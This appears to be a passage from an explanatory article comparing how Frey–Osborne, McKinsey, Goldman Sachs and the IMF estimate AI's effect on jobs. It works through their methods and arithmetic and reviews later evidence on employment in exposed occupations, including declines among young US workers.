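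Coelli and Borland tested the original Frey–Osborne scores on about 700 US occupations from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent and the others by about 11 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label, with growth 6.6 percentage points lower for an occupation scored at 100 percent than for one scored at 0.

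Most of that relationship disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for an older classification of occupations as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. Employment in routine cognitive occupations, such as clerical work, grew by about 1 percent, against 11 or 12 percent in the other groups. Frey and Osborne's scores added little to what this classification already explained over these five years, although the pair had called such frameworks inadequate for the new technology. One large error was their high-risk rating for personal care aides, whose employment rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

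Neither test can show whether 47, 14 or 9 percent was right. Both compare growth across occupations with different risk scores, but those percentages depend on how many scores exceed 70 percent. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the high-risk share to zero.

### The bottlenecks that AI has passed

Both tests end before generative AI was widely used. In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion can no longer count as a bottleneck in Frey and Osborne's sense.

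Generative AI has also removed part of the creative bottleneck. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was stating human creative values clearly enough to program them. Generative AI learns from examples instead, and it now produces poems, music and jokes, all of which they had listed as creative work. The persuasion study does not test the other barriers they described, such as handling irregular objects or caring for a patient in person.

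These advances matter most for the occupations that looked safest in 2013, which included most jobs in management, education and the arts. Low-risk occupations had average ratings of 48 for persuasion and 51 for originality, compared with 32 for both in high-risk ones. New labels would probably raise some of the low-risk occupations' risk scores, but Frey and Osborne's standard requires machines to do every task in a job, and a head teacher has many tasks besides persuading people.

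Updating the 47 percent would require someone to relabel the 70 occupations, because the experts who labelled them had the technology of 2013 in mind. Deleting persuasion from the nine variables would not be enough. The newer exposure scores are based on what language models can do.

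## How McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the IMF get from tasks to jobs

McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the IMF all start from descriptions of what workers do, as Frey and Osborne did, but they don't estimate whether a machine could do a whole occupation. McKinsey estimates how many hours of work machines could take over and how soon firms will adopt those machines. Goldman Sachs estimates what share of each occupation's work generative AI could do. The IMF ranks occupations by how much their work overlaps with what AI can do, and then by how likely people are to stay in charge of that work.

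### McKinsey and the speed of adoption

McKinsey published its forecast in *Jobs lost, jobs gained* in December 2017. Its researchers had split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and rated the level each activity required of 18 capabilities, such as understanding language, recognising patterns and moving objects. If existing technology could reach the required levels, they counted the hours people spend on that activity as automatable. Those hours came to about half of the world's paid work, but fewer than 5 percent of occupations consisted entirely of automatable activities.

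The researchers then estimated how much of this work firms would automate by 2030. Someone has to turn the technology into a product, the product has to cost less than local wages, and firms have to adopt it. If all of this happens late, firms automate almost none of the hours by 2030. If it happens early, they automate about 30 percent, and the midpoint is about 15 percent. McKinsey's figures imply a workforce of about 2.7 billion:

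0.15 × 2.7 billion = about 400 million workers

0.30 × 2.7 billion = about 800 million workers.

McKinsey's range for workers displaced by 2030, from close to zero up to 800 million, comes almost entirely from different assumptions about how quickly automation is adopted. Someone could accept all of McKinsey's judgements about what machines can do and still expect hardly any displacement by that date. The calculation also turns saved hours directly into displaced workers, although employers may keep their staff and give them other work.

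McKinsey's other well-known range is the number of displaced workers who would have to move to a different kind of occupation, from 75 million in the midpoint scenario to 375 million in the fastest. So in the midpoint scenario, about 325 million of the 400 million displaced workers would find jobs similar to their old ones.

McKinsey separately estimated that rising incomes, ageing populations, and investment in buildings and energy could create work for 555 million to 890 million more people by 2030. Even the low end of that range exceeds the 400 million workers displaced in the midpoint scenario, but only the top exceeds the 800 million displaced in the fastest one. The extra demand depends on economic growth and government spending as well as technology, and the new jobs may be in different countries from the lost ones.

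McKinsey's newer report, *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), covers only the United States and estimates that existing technology could automate 57 percent of work hours there. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, could do 44 percent, according to *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (Ozimek, 2025), leaving about 13 percent for robots. The 57 percent estimate assumes that companies redesign their work around automation. Like the 2017 estimate of "about half", it makes no allowance for adoption, so it does not update the 800 million figure.

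### Goldman Sachs and the share of exposed work

Hatzius and colleagues marked 13 of 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET as exposed to generative AI, including getting information, analysing data, scheduling and administrative work. O*NET also rates the difficulty of each activity on a scale from 1 to 7, and the economists assumed that AI could manage up to level 4. In data analysis, level 4 means working out the interest cost of financing a new building, while level 6 means analysing the cost of medical care in all US hospitals.

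Goldman Sachs economists calculated the share of each occupation's essential work that was exposed to AI automation, giving more weight to important and complex activities. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour.

In a simplified, invented occupation, processing information at level 3 has a weight of 3, analysing data at level 5 also has a weight of 3, and negotiating with clients has a weight of 4. Only processing information is both on the list and easy enough, so the exposed share is 3 ÷ 10 = 30 percent. If AI could manage level 5, analysing data would also count and the share would be 60 percent.

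The estimated share of work that AI could do averaged 25 percent in the United States. It was 46 percent in office and administrative support and 6 percent in construction. About two-thirds of occupations had some exposure, and in most of those AI could do between a quarter and half of the work.

The economists next sorted jobs by exposed share, "for illustration":

| Exposed share of the work | Assumed effect | Share of US employment |
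|---|---|---|
| At least 50 percent | AI probably replaces the worker | 7 percent |
| 10 to 49 percent | AI probably assists the worker | 63 percent |
| Under 10 percent | Little or no effect | 30 percent |

The exposure data don't show that replacement begins at 50 percent. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, argued on a 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast that which tasks a machine takes over matters more than how many. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the work, so the number of drivers rose and wages fell. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer but better-paid proofreaders. The share of a job's tasks that are exposed can't distinguish between these two cases.

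The 25 percent estimate depends little on how difficult the work is. When Hatzius and colleagues raised the difficulty limit from level 4 to level 6, the exposed share rose only to 27 percent. When they let AI work with robots, it rose to 35 percent. AI has improved a great deal since March 2023, but raising the difficulty limit would barely change the estimate unless the list of activities were also revised. The list leaves out creative thinking and selling or influencing others, two O*NET activities that generative AI can now partly do.

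To reach a world total, the economists adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed no effect on farming in emerging economies. This gave 18 percent of the world's work, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. The two figures imply a base of about 1.7 billion jobs:

300 million ÷ 0.18 = about 1,670 million.

Goldman Sachs's estimate of 300 million is far below the 2.7 billion workers implied by McKinsey's figures. Hatzius and colleagues don't state which workforce they based their estimate on, so it may leave out a large part of the world's workers.

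Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) also drops "the equivalent of" from the figure, giving it as 300 million jobs exposed to automation. The original report mixes units too, in a chart that puts Goldman's 25 percent between McKinsey's 23 percent and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, as if all three were shares of employment exposed to automation. But the 23 percent is McKinsey's midpoint for the share of US work hours that firms would have automated by 2030, and the 47 percent is the share of workers in high-risk occupations.

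### Goldman Sachs's forecasts of displacement

Goldman Sachs has since forecast displacement as well as exposure. *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimates that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers if firms adopt it widely, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. The bank's economists used a different method from the one behind the 7 percent figure in 2023, so the new estimate does not directly confirm the earlier one. They forecast that AI would raise output per worker by 15 percent and applied the historical relationship between such gains and job losses, as Fortune (2026) explained.

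By June 2026 Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast from 6.5 to 9 percent of workers displaced. Joseph Briggs, who leads the bank's global economics team, put this at 15 million workers over ten years on the Goldman Sachs podcast. The productivity assumption was still 15 percent, so the increase seems to come from a higher estimate of how many workers each gain displaces. The earlier forecast implies that every 1 percent of extra productivity displaces 0.43 percent of workers, and the newer one implies 0.6 percent.

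Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than 1 percentage point in any year, because the losses would be spread out and most people would find other work. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, which equals the number displaced.

It is uncertain whether job creation will speed up. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu said on the same podcast that no general economic law ensures that new jobs will match lost ones. He expected a net job loss of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years. The 2023 report by Hatzius and colleagues gives some support for this caution, citing research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo which found that since the 1980s technology had displaced American workers faster than it created new work for them.

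In October 2026 Briggs added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs also found that firms tend to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and fell sharply in downturns. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

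So far, companies have attributed comparatively few layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sarah Dong and Briggs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while 15 million over ten years would be 125,000 a month. The comparison is rough, because the count leaves out unfilled vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave, and because most firms have yet to adopt AI (25 percent of US business establishments used it in the latest Census Bureau survey).

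The layoff count also depends on what companies choose to announce. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October 2026, although AI had not become less capable of replacing workers.

Goldman's economists also estimated that construction linked to data centres had added 319,000 jobs since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction. Subtracting the layoffs from this number doesn't give AI's net effect, because the layoff figure is a count of announced cuts and the construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the data centres are finished.

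### The IMF's two rankings

The IMF figure comes from Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-AI*, a staff paper that does not necessarily represent the institution's views. They used an exposure index by the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans, which compares ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, with 52 human abilities. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average:

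exposure = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I).

For each ability, A is its overlap with AI, L is the level the occupation requires and I is how important the ability is to that occupation. Suppose a job needs only reading, which has an overlap of 0.9, and lifting, which has an overlap of 0.1. If reading has a combined weight of 8 and lifting 2, exposure is 0.74. If the weights are reversed, it is 0.26.

A high exposure score can be good or bad for workers, so IMF staff added an index of complementarity in *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023). The index uses O*NET data on skills and the setting of the work, such as how important the decisions are and how serious a mistake would be. Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed, but judges score high on complementarity because society is unlikely to let AI give rulings unsupervised. Clerical workers have less of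 this protection.

The choice of these factors depends on judgements about what people will accept, and those judgements may change. For example, patients may prefer advice from AI to no advice where doctors are scarce.

Cazzaniga and colleagues called an occupation's exposure or complementarity high if it was above the median for all occupations. They then counted the workers in each group across 142 countries.

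| Countries | High exposure | Of which high complementarity | Of which low complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 40 percent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Advanced economies | 60 percent | 27 percent | 33 percent |
| Emerging market economies | 40 percent | 16 percent | 24 percent |
| Low-income countries | 26 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent |

In low-income countries, exposed jobs make up 26 percent of total employment, and exposed jobs with low complementarity make up 18 percent. Low-income countries therefore have a smaller share of exposed jobs than advanced economies, but a larger proportion of those jobs have low complementarity (69 percent, compared with 55 percent).

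The 40 percent depends almost entirely on the cut-off, which classes about half of occupations as highly exposed, however capable AI is. The worldwide share of workers is below half because many people work in less exposed occupations, such as farming. Suppose there are ten occupations and the five most exposed employ 40 percent of workers. If only the top three counted, and they employed 22 percent, the estimate would fall to that figure without any change in the technology. If AI's overlap with every occupation doubled, the ranking would stay the same and so would the 40 percent.

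Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that both indices are relative. The 40 percent figure is still useful for comparing countries, but it doesn't measure how many jobs AI could do or even affect. The same problem applies to the widely repeated claim that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies may suffer, because a median cut-off for complementarity tends to divide jobs roughly in half anyway.

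In comparing countries, the IMF's staff assumed that people in an occupation do similar tasks everywhere. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* found large differences in exposure between rich and poor countries, mostly because workers in the same occupation do different tasks. With these task differences included, exposure in low-income countries was about 0.8 standard deviations (measured among US workers) lower than in high-income ones. The IMF's gap between 60 and 26 percent may therefore be too small.

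### Has employment fallen in exposed occupations?

The OECD paper *Artificial intelligence and employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2021) found no clear overall relationship between AI exposure and employment growth before generative AI. It compared occupations in 23 countries from 2012 to 2019, using a version of the Felten index to measure exposure. Employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations where people used computers heavily, while working hours fell more in the more exposed occupations where they used computers little. Workers with digital skills may have been better able to use AI, or demand for computer-based work may have been growing for other reasons.

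The clearest sign of a change since then is in the employment of young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and found that, after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The gap has since widened. According to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026), a Stanford study of August 2026 estimated that employment in the younger group was about 19 percent below where it would otherwise have been.

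AI may not explain all of this. Technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which would hit young programmers hardest. The 2025 study compared occupations within the same firm, so its result would not come from firms that cut all hiring equally, but it could still come from firms that cut mainly junior programmers.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, chatbots had made no significant difference to pay or hours, even though many workers used them and reported saving time.

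The two results can both be right. The Danish survey covered people who already had jobs, so it would largely miss graduates who weren't hired, while the American payroll study would capture the drop in hiring. If AI has mainly reduced recruitment, young people's employment will fall first, with little change in the pay or hours of experienced staff.

In August 2025 Goldman Sachs economists found no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment or layoffs. By December 2026 they had found that US industries with higher AI adoption had weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, and Lichtenberg reports that the relationship was statistically significant. The later test measures use of AI instead of exposure to it, which may be one reason it found a relationship. But industries that adopt AI quickly, such as software and publishing, may also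 be shrinking for other reasons.

The effect on the whole economy is still small. Briggs put it at 10,000 to 15,000 fewer jobs added each month in mid-2026. In an August 2026 note, Goldman's economists described the hiring problems as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). If firms do most of their automation during recessions, as Briggs found, these studies may understate AI's effect on employment in the next one.
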